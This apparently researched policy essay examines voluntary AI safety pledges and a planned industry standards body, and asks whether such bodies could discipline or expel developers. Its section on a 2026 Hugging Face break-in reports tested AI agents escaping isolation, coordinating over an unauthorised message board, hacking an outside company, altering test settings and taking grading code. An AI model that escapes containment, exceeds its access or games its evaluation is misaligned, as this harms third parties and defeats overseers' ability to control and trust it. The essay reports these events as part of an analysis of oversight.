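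### The pledges of 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. They said they would test new models before release, with help from outside experts, and publish reports on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other promises were to share information about risks, encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, research harms to society, and use AI to help solve problems such as cancer.

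Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, according to a White House fact sheet summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Apple followed in July 2024. The first companies said their promises would stand until laws covering much the same issues took effect, but they gave the White House no right to inspect anything. The officials who had collected the promises left office in January 2025.

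At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level at which the company would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

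That last promise is the most demanding in the pledges, because keeping it could mean abandoning a product worth billions of dollars. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether a model has crossed it.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the frontier developers have to a trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Under the admission criteria announced at its launch, a company must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to take part in joint work. The criteria don't describe how a member could lose its place.

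In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. In principle this lets competitors learn early about one another's problems, but the Forum does not inspect members to find out what they have left out.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration also began with voluntary testing. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that after an executive order of 2 June 2026, officials drew up a framework that lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

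The accord that Trump called "morally binding" followed on 29 September. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not.

Each company promised to adopt internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models act as their developers intend) and stop the models from hacking into other systems. Each also promised to give an internal team enough authority to oversee those controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

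The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". But on the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails, so signatories had little reason to think that breaking the accord would soon bring legislation.

### Who set the 31 December deadline

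The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, as the White House says the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

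The deadlines have no legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which first reported the dates, as describing the accord as nonbinding. The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, has no known power to punish a company that misses a deadline. Trump announced it on social media in October without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that he asked it to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies.

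The task force's leaders know how government-backed self-regulation works. Jay Clayton, the chair, used to run the SEC, which oversees FINRA, and Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which takes referrals from NAD. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AI oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance. The task force is also reviewing what existing law allows and what Congress might do.

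The deadlines require each company to hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. The company could ask the auditor to help write them, which might make them more practical, but the auditor would then be judging its own advice. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so two companies could both pass their audits with very different controls.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no audit a year later. It will at least be easy to establish whether the company has hired an auditor.

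### The planned Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea, and by September they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted a body with federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies decided to go ahead without the government, and people familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

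The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors. This could fill a gap in the accord, because a company can now hire any firm and call it independent.

The accord's signatories have to hire their auditors by 31 December, so most will probably choose them before the Authority can certify anyone. If the Authority later found one of those auditors unqualified, it would have to tell one of its founding companies to dismiss a firm already working there. A new body with three members would find it easier to approve the auditors its members already had.

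Very little is public about who else could join or what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Stan reported in September that the plans did not yet set out enforcement powers. The accord's other three signatories, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not among the founders. In The Jerusalem Post's account of the December meeting, the White House did not mention the Authority. The founders copied FINRA's general form, but companies are not legally required to join the Authority.

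### Scores for keeping the 2023 and 2024 promises

The most direct test of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and used it to score the 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half.

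The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. The low average comes mainly from the companies that showed nothing.

The study's scores reflected only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Some companies have a fair reason for silence, since a detailed description of their security measures could help a thief. But the White House commitments gave outsiders no right to check those measures in private, so they cannot tell whether a silent company is protecting its weights.

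The Seoul commitments are easier to test, since each signatory had to produce a safety framework by February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. That left eight of the 20 signatories without one, including Mistral, the leading French developer. There is no sign that anyone removed the eight from the list of signatories.

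The published frameworks also scored poorly on quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent.

The criteria require more than the signatories promised in Seoul, so a score of 35 percent does not mean that a company broke 65 percent of its pledge. However, the companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and this fault, one of the most common, directly concerns the pledge. Without such a threshold, it is very hard to show that a company went ahead with a model it had promised to stop.

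For the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of independent experts graded seven AI developers on their overall safety practices. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the grades depend on the panel's judgement, but the index compares the companies publicly, which their own association does not do.

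### Two late documents

In 2023 Google promised to publish safety reports for all significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model only 22 days later, on 16 April. Google explained the delay by saying that the March release was experimental. The 2023 text sets no deadline for a report, so Google could argue that it had kept the promise.

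According to TIME, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and the dispute largely ended there because no body could rule on it. In a similar dispute over advertising, the National Advertising Division would have published a decision.

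xAI's case was clearer. The company published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but the draft covered only future models not yet in development. xAI promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that the deadline had passed without one.

In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without any documentation of its safety testing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and one called the release reckless. They were speaking for themselves, not their employers, but their criticism is the nearest thing to peer pressure among the signatories that outsiders could see. In August xAI published a report on Grok 4 and a final framework.

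The criticism may have led xAI to publish sooner, or the company may have been planning to publish anyway. xAI missed its own deadline by about three months and faced no formal consequence. The following year Elon Musk, xAI's founder, signed the White House accord alongside the companies whose researchers had complained.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models.

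METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI reported that on 19 July five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, where they changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

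OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that months earlier OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity. Executives had pressed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

It is unclear which pledge OpenAI broke. In 2023 it promised to test its models for dangerous cyber capabilities, and the agents escaped during roughly that kind of test. It also promised to protect its model weights, but the agents are not known to have stolen any. The Seoul commitments fit better because they cover risks during development as well as after release, but a critic would still have to show that OpenAI had crossed a limit it had set for itself.

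OpenAI's fellow signatories do not appear to have disciplined it, and there is no public record of the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI co-founded, suspending or reprimanding it. The Forum's information-sharing agreement may have helped other members protect themselves, but the public would probably not hear about that. About ten weeks after the break-in, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord. OpenAI is also helping to found the body that would write the industry's rules for reporting such incidents.

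The other signatories responded as a group by making a new promise. The accord's clause about stopping models from hacking addresses the kind of failure that had just happened, and it is more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments. But it applies only to future conduct, and OpenAI accepted it on the same terms as everyone else.

A legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. They argue that the fact that the agents acted on their own does not excuse OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that California also sued on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

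By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI how it contains and tests its models. It had reportedly asked Anthropic too, since Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think European law exempts such tests as research.

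None of these cases had produced a judgment or a fine by early December. They rest on general law, so OpenAI would probably have faced most of them even if it had never signed a pledge. The pledges could still be used in court as evidence of what OpenAI knew it ought to do.

### Whether any AI body has expelled a member

No AI industry body is publicly known to have suspended or expelled a company for breaking a safety pledge. No such case appears in the reports on the accord and its deadlines, the planned Standards Authority and the Hugging Face break-in, or in the Frontier Model Forum's announcements about its membership and its information-sharing agreement. A private suspension would not appear in these sources, but it would be hard to hide for long in a group of six companies, particularly if the suspended company stopped appearing at joint events.

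The Forum is also little more than three years old and has had four to six members for most of that time, so even a fairly strict body might not have expelled anyone yet. The lack of any public reprimand is more significant, because Google, xAI and OpenAI all gave outsiders grounds to ask for one. The Forum had less standing to criticise xAI, which was not a founder or early member.

An older organisation, the Partnership on AI, has lost members by resignation. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others founded it in 2016 to work on responsible AI with universities and campaign groups. Baidu, the Chinese search company, and Access Now, a digital rights group, both left in 2020. Access Now complained that it had seen no evidence of the Partnership changing its corporate members' attitudes, and the companies it was criticising stayed.

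One AI company has been suspended from an academic contest. In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a competition in image-recognition software, barred Baidu from submitting results for 12 months. The rules allowed each team two attempts a week on the test server. Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 attempts in under six months, which let it adjust its software to the test. The organisers could count the attempts because they ran the server, and they did not depend on Baidu for money. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

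## Does the older record apply to frontier AI developers?

Industry bodies have expelled members only under some conditions, so the prospects for AI pledges depend on which of those conditions apply to AI developers.

| Feature | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Closest older case | Effect on expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Three founders of the planned body, perhaps a dozen frontier developers | Nuclear power | Less likely |
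| Shared reputation | Strong with the public, weaker with customers | Chemicals | Pulls both ways |
| Visibility of breaches | Good for missing documents, poor for conduct | Signatory lists in finance | More likely for paperwork, less for misconduct |
| How fast rules go out of date | Within months | Advertising | Less likely |
| Value of membership | Mainly reputation | Chemicals | Easier to impose, but weak |
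| Strength of firms outside | High | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Less likely |

### Few firms and a partly shared reputation

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a compulsory body for AI would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000 or more. At FINRA's expulsion rate of about 1.1 per 1,000 members a year, such a body would expel one member roughly every 75 years. With only three members, it would expel one about every 300 years.

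Thomas sees an advantage in small numbers, because a fraudster like Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers but not among a dozen AI developers. Thomas's second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), adds that members will want their rivals scrutinised, since every rule costs some companies more than others. NAD's record in advertising supports this, as competitors bring most of its cases. But in its complaint against T-Mobile, Verizon only wanted the advertisements changed. A small AI body may therefore receive many complaints and still expel nobody.

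The public seems to judge AI developers together, much as people living far from Dow's plants judged Dow by the whole chemical industry. Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Customers can be more selective. Austin also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explaining how his company's approach to safety differs from Anthropic's: "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Customers who dislike that view can switch to Anthropic, so an accident at one developer could win business for another. Early nuclear utilities mostly served separate territories, so they had much less to gain from another utility's accident.

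A shared reputation gives members a reason to discipline one another, but not necessarily to expel anyone. Canadian chemical industry officials worried that expelling a polluter would end their influence over a company that could still embarrass them, and AI developers could reason the same way.

### What outsiders can see, and how long a rule lasts

Researchers could check Responsible Care against a public database of toxic emissions, but AI developers' training methods and internal test results are mostly secret. Outside evaluators get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the think tank Council on Foreign Relations. Anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, but few outsiders could have judged how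 carefully xAI had tested the model. An AI industry body would therefore find it easiest to remove members for failing to publish reports, as the UN Global Compact does.

Even an evaluator with full access might struggle to prove misconduct. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top, and published results often leave out how uncertain they are. Unlike the chemical distributors that refused an audit, a company accused of releasing a dangerous model could plausibly blame the test.

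The tests will also change quickly. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps every quarter at first. At that rate, a case as long as FINRA's against Alpine Securities, which began in 2019, would span about 28 versions of the test, and the model in dispute would probably be obsolete. Advertising bodies have a milder form of this problem when they rule on a campaign that has already ended. A duty to admit inspectors or publish a report lasts much longer than a test score, so it gives a body firmer grounds for expulsion.

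### Membership that is worth little, and strong rivals outside

An American company can sell an AI model without belonging to any industry body. Hassabis expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige", but a company would earn it by building a sufficiently capable model, so a developer that broke the safety rules would still qualify. Membership would become much more valuable in the later stage of his plan, when a frontier model would have to pass the body's assessment before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

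An expelled developer would also join other strong developers outside the body. Some release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no penalty can recall the copies. Others are in China, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that it is unclear why they would heed an American standards body. Elon Musk evidently thinks the Chinese developers matter. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September he proposed that American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models.

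Members are less willing to bind themselves to rules when strong competitors remain outside the body. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Expelling a major developer would add another competitor that the body's rules don't bind. The American forestry association could expel 15 members in one year because the remaining members still owned most of the country's industrial timberland.

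Compulsory membership would make expulsion a stronger threat but harder to use. FINRA can close a small broker because customers have thousands of others to choose from. Closing one of a dozen AI developers would disrupt every business that had built its products on that developer's models. INPO's power of suspension has the same drawback, and INPO has apparently never used it. An AI body with FINRA's powers would therefore probably have the same expulsion record as INPO. It could still be effective if it had lesser penalties that its members feared.

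### The case for an industry-run body

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on outside testing and on bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Most of the published arguments concern a body under federal supervision, like the one Google proposed that June, so they only partly support the unsupervised body that the three companies are now planning.

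The most common argument for having private bodies regulate AI is speed. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls Google's proposal "nimble". The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) contrasts the pace of AI with that of federal rulemaking. The argument depends on private bodies writing rules faster than governments do. FINRA's process is evidence that they can, since its minor rule changes take effect on publication and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. But industry bodies can be slow to enforce their rules. Responsible Care took about 18 years to get its members through compulsory audits, and FINRA fined Sonenshine & Company eight years after first warning it.

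A private body could also hire people whom the government can't afford. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Expertise makes a body more likely to detect a breach, but it doesn't make the penalty heavier. INPO's expert inspectors recognised Peach Bottom's problems more than two years before the plant closed, but the company didn't act on their warnings.

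Hassabis also wants to begin before Congress acts. Developers would voluntarily share models for up to 30 days before release, and the review would become compulsory once it had been shown to work. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, similarly calls the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had been harsher about the administration's earlier testing scheme, objecting that a voluntary, invitation-only framework would not settle anyone's concerns (Cato Institute, *Cato’s Londoño*).

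This argument depends on the voluntary stage leading to a compulsory one. The forestry association made its code compulsory within two years, but it already had members who wanted to stay. In AI, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts a lax self-regulatory body in this situation, because an industry raises its enforcement only as far as it expects the government to go.

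An August article from the Cato Institute makes a more careful case for self-regulation. Under its proposal, technical experts would test models, private organisations would update the standards, and a federal agency would make the final decision on anything that kept a developer out of the market. The article warns that this division of responsibility may not last. In the 1930s the stock exchanges largely governed themselves while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as the SEC's chairman put it. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and penalties.

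The difficulty for Cato is that a private body with the power to shut down a company needs close public supervision, which brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The Alpine case supports this. Cato prefers several specialised bodies, each supervised by the agency that knows its field, but concedes that developers might then seek out the most lenient one. Forestry companies' freedom to choose their certifier already illustrates this risk.

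### The case against relying on it

In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings, 2026), former Federal Communications Commission chair Tom Wheeler objects that the White House accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This matters only if companies use that freedom to set easy standards, and the evidence suggests they often do. The safety frameworks that developers published after the Seoul summit generally didn't specify when the developers would stop. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that developers have since backslid on safety commitments. The British drug industry's suspension of Novo Nordisk is a good counterexample, but in that case a separate authority had already judged the breach.

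An earlier Brookings article, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, predicts a "race to the bottom" unless safety standards are uniform and enforceable. Anthropic's abandoned guarantee fits that prediction. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), also from Brookings, argues that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. Legislation may be necessary, but it is unlikely to be enough. The SEC had full legal authority over Madoff's advisory business but missed the fraud.

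In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulation could be a piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing". He assumes that private bodies need a public authority behind them, and most of the older cases support this. INPO needed the NRC at Peach Bottom, and NAD relies on the FTC when advertisers refuse to cooperate. The chemical distributors are a partial exception, because the pressure on them came from the manufacturers that supplied them. Large corporate customers could in principle put similar pressure on AI developers.

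Outside testing alone is unlikely to change how AI developers behave. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that testers can find a model's faults but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix those faults. Compulsory audits had no discernible effect on Responsible Care members' emissions, which supports her view.

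### Whether the design decides

Nguyen and colleagues think a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but that its success will depend on choices about its independence, security, legitimacy, access to models and methods of measurement. They compare industry funding to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FSC's certifiers have the same conflict of interest.

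The older record supports them up to a point. The British drug association, which has an independent authority to rule on complaints, has suspended well-known members. The American chemical association had no such authority and relied on peer pressure. However, design could not have saved the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, because American politics had made membership a liability. INPO also benefited from industry conditions that nobody had designed, such as similar reactors and little competition between its early members.

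Secrecy may be harder to design around. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset, whereas tests of frontier models soon will. If the body punished a developer for breaking a rule about biological weapons, it might be unable to publish its reasons. The public would then have to trust the decision, as it has to trust INPO's secret ratings.

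### If a single breach could be catastrophic

Every penalty in the older record works only if somebody is left to impose it and the industry can learn from the case. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, expelling its developer would be useless. Thomas argues that lawsuits have the same weakness, because courts act after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds that amount, a larger disaster does not bring a larger penalty.

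This is a serious objection to waiting for harm, but bodies can also punish the omissions that make harm more likely. The chemical distributors terminated 12 members for refusing verification, and the NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because its operators were sleeping on duty. Neither action required an accident. An AI body could likewise penalise a developer for skipping a test or failing to report an incident. If one skipped test in 100 led to disaster, the body would on average have 99 chances to punish one before the first disaster.

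*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, takes the same approach. It notes that the Pentagon stations inspectors inside weapons factories rather than waiting for a weapon to misfire.

Penalties for skipping tests or reports work only if the tests can find the danger. A developer could run every required test, file every report and still release a model with a fault that nobody had thought to look for. A review in the month before release would also miss accidents during development, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Thomas would therefore require safety evaluations even for models that a developer uses only internally.

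The penalty must also take effect before the developer releases the model. Expulsion from a voluntary body would not stop a release, and appeals like Alpine's could take years. For the worst risks, the older record is therefore more useful as evidence about inspections and early warnings than about expulsion.

### Whether the founders would shut out smaller rivals

Steele worries that regulation could entrench a few established companies and enrich their investors while the public pays. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the planned Standards Authority would create a barrier to entry and make it harder for open-weight developers to help write the standards. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is not a founder, reportedly advised President Trump against such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). But Meta is a large company,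 and Zuckerberg may simply have wanted fewer rules.

Thomas replies that compliance would cost little compared with the billions of dollars a frontier model already costs. This is persuasive for companies that train such models, but less so for a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier and put open-source representatives on the board, which would help if the founders kept both promises.

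The older record contains little evidence of large firms expelling small ones to remove competition. FINRA expels mostly small brokers, but most brokers are small. The founders of an AI body could more easily exclude rivals through its entry rules. Thomas, who acknowledges that incumbents would want to draw the boundary of membership to their own advantage, would let a government supervisor draw it. The planned Authority has no supervisor. According to 李, it would itself set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. 李 also says that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round but could later have to meet the Authority's standards.

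## Enforcement rules that would give AI pledges force

An AI industry body with three to twelve members will probably never expel one, so its rules have to work without expulsion. The White House accord has no penalties, but other industries already use most of the enforcement rules it lacks.

### Duties that a company can be shown to have broken

The accord commits its signatories to "robust internal controls", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A company accused of breaking that promise could always argue that its controls were robust enough. The chemical distributors' association could terminate 12 members because its rule required them to admit a verifier, and they had plainly refused. A comparably clear rule for AI would require a developer to give an outside evaluator at least 30 days of access to a frontier model before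 release, and to publish the evaluator's signed summary by release day.

The rule needs careful definitions of "frontier model" and "release". The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The total includes operations used in any later substantial modification, so a developer couldn't easily escape the rule by calling a new model an update. "Release" should mean giving access to anyone outside the company except contracted testers. Under that definition, Google could not have excused its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental.

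A second duty should cover models that only the developer uses, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. For example, the duty could require developers to report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours.

Developers will need to revise their promises as the technology changes, but they shouldn't be able to weaken a promise just before they would have broken it. Revisions that strengthen a promise could take effect immediately, and those that weaken it only after 60 days' public notice.

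### Auditors and judges

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. When Schweighofer wanted to return to FSC, however, FSC chose the inspector itself. An AI body could do the same for every test by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning them by lot, and paying them from a common fund. A developer could reject an evaluator only for a specific conflict of interest, such as shares in a competitor.

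An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this design. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Some of the 473 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less. The method may work less well for AI, because inspectors can repeat a smokestack reading but may have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

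The FRONTIER Act would make auditors only partly independent of developers. The government would license "independent verification organizations", but each very large developer would still hire its own. The risk of losing a licence gives an auditor a reason not to be lenient. However, FSC's certifiers also risk losing their accreditation, and critics still accuse them of leniency.

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises or whether its product is safe. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares the safety check to a crash test. The public needs both checks, but enforcing a pledge requires only checking whether the company kept its promises, which is much easier.

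Whoever judges the evidence should not work for a competitor. The British drug industry leaves rulings on its code to a separate authority, and an AI body could appoint a panel of three people who do not work for, consult for or own shares in any frontier developer. The panel should also set the penalty, using a published scale. In the drug industry the association's board sets the penalty, but if an AI body had three developers as members, its board would consist of the accused company and its two main rivals.

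An executive of McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a boiler safety device, sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. His company arranged for a reply on the society's letterhead that cast doubt on a rival device made by Hydrolevel, and its salespeople used the reply to win customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law.

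### Publishing decisions, raising penalties and pursuing firms that leave

The National Advertising Division publishes its decisions with the advertiser's name. An AI body should likewise publish its decisions with the company's name, within two weeks of each ruling. Each decision should state the duty, the evidence and the penalty. Information that could help someone build a weapon would go only to the government.

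An industry body may keep its decisions secret unless its rules require it to publish them. ARI (2026) published a coalition letter urging President Trump to release the confidential framework under which officials review frontier models. Outsiders who don't know the framework can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

Penalties should escalate in steps, with fixed deadlines. A developer that filed a report late would first get a private notice and five working days to respond, then a published reprimand, then a financial penalty. After that, the body would suspend the developer's voting rights and its use of the body's mark until an audit showed improvement, much as the drug association did with Novo Nordisk. A developer that released an untested model would go straight to the financial penalty, because a warning would come too late.

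Appeals should not make delay profitable, which they apparently did for Alpine Securities. A developer that appeals could pay the penalty into an account that neither side controls until the appeal ends.

Resigning should not let a member escape discipline either. FINRA can discipline a broker for two years after it leaves, and FSC disassociated from APRIL after the company withdrew from certification. An AI developer could agree by contract, when it joins, that the body may still judge what it did as a member for two years after it resigns. If a member resigned during an investigation, the body would also announce the resignation, which PRI promises its signatories it will not do.

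### Penalties that could replace expulsion

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | The body's panel | The body already holds the money | A large deposit discourages joining |
| Contract damages | A court | The firm cannot escape by resigning | Slow, and losses are hard to prove |
| Loss of insurance | Insurers | Insurers have their own money at risk | Developers may not need the insurance |
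| Loss of government contracts | Public agencies | Costs the firm revenue and prestige | Agencies may depend on the model |
| Loss of computing supply | Cloud and chip companies | Can stop a developer's work | Raises the greatest antitrust risk |
| Referral to a regulator | The body, then the regulator | Applies to non-members too | The regulator may do nothing |

A deposit is the most promising of these for a voluntary body, because the developer pays while it still wants to join. The deposit should rise with revenue, since a sum that worries a start-up would mean little to Google. American courts generally refuse to enforce a pre-agreed sum meant purely as punishment, so the contract would have to justify the amount as a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, including the cost of emergency testing and the damage to other members' reputations.

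Contract damages also require somebody to sue. Fellow members may hesitate because they could be the next defendants. The contract could give the right to sue to an independent trustee, who would have no AI model of their own to protect.

Insurance disciplines nuclear companies because they must buy it and their only insurer reads the inspection reports. Neither is true of AI developers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a federal bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would give developers more reason to buy insurance, and insurers more reason to ask about skipped tests.

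Federal agencies can already bar an irresponsible contractor from new contracts, generally for up to three years. But only a few companies make the best models, and an agency that relies on one of these companies won't want to bar it. A government could also use the penalty to punish a developer for political reasons. That danger is greater when the rules are secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the administration's unpublished review framework as "voluntary" in name only.

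Losing access to computing would hurt most developers severely, but Google is less exposed than the companies it would help to judge because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. A cloud company could still write a safety condition into its own contracts, as chemical manufacturers did with their distributors. It should make that decision alone, because antitrust law treats agreements among competitors to cut off a rival's supplies especially harshly.

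### When expelling a competitor breaks antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts presume that some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Two Supreme Court cases help show which approach courts would take to an expulsion.

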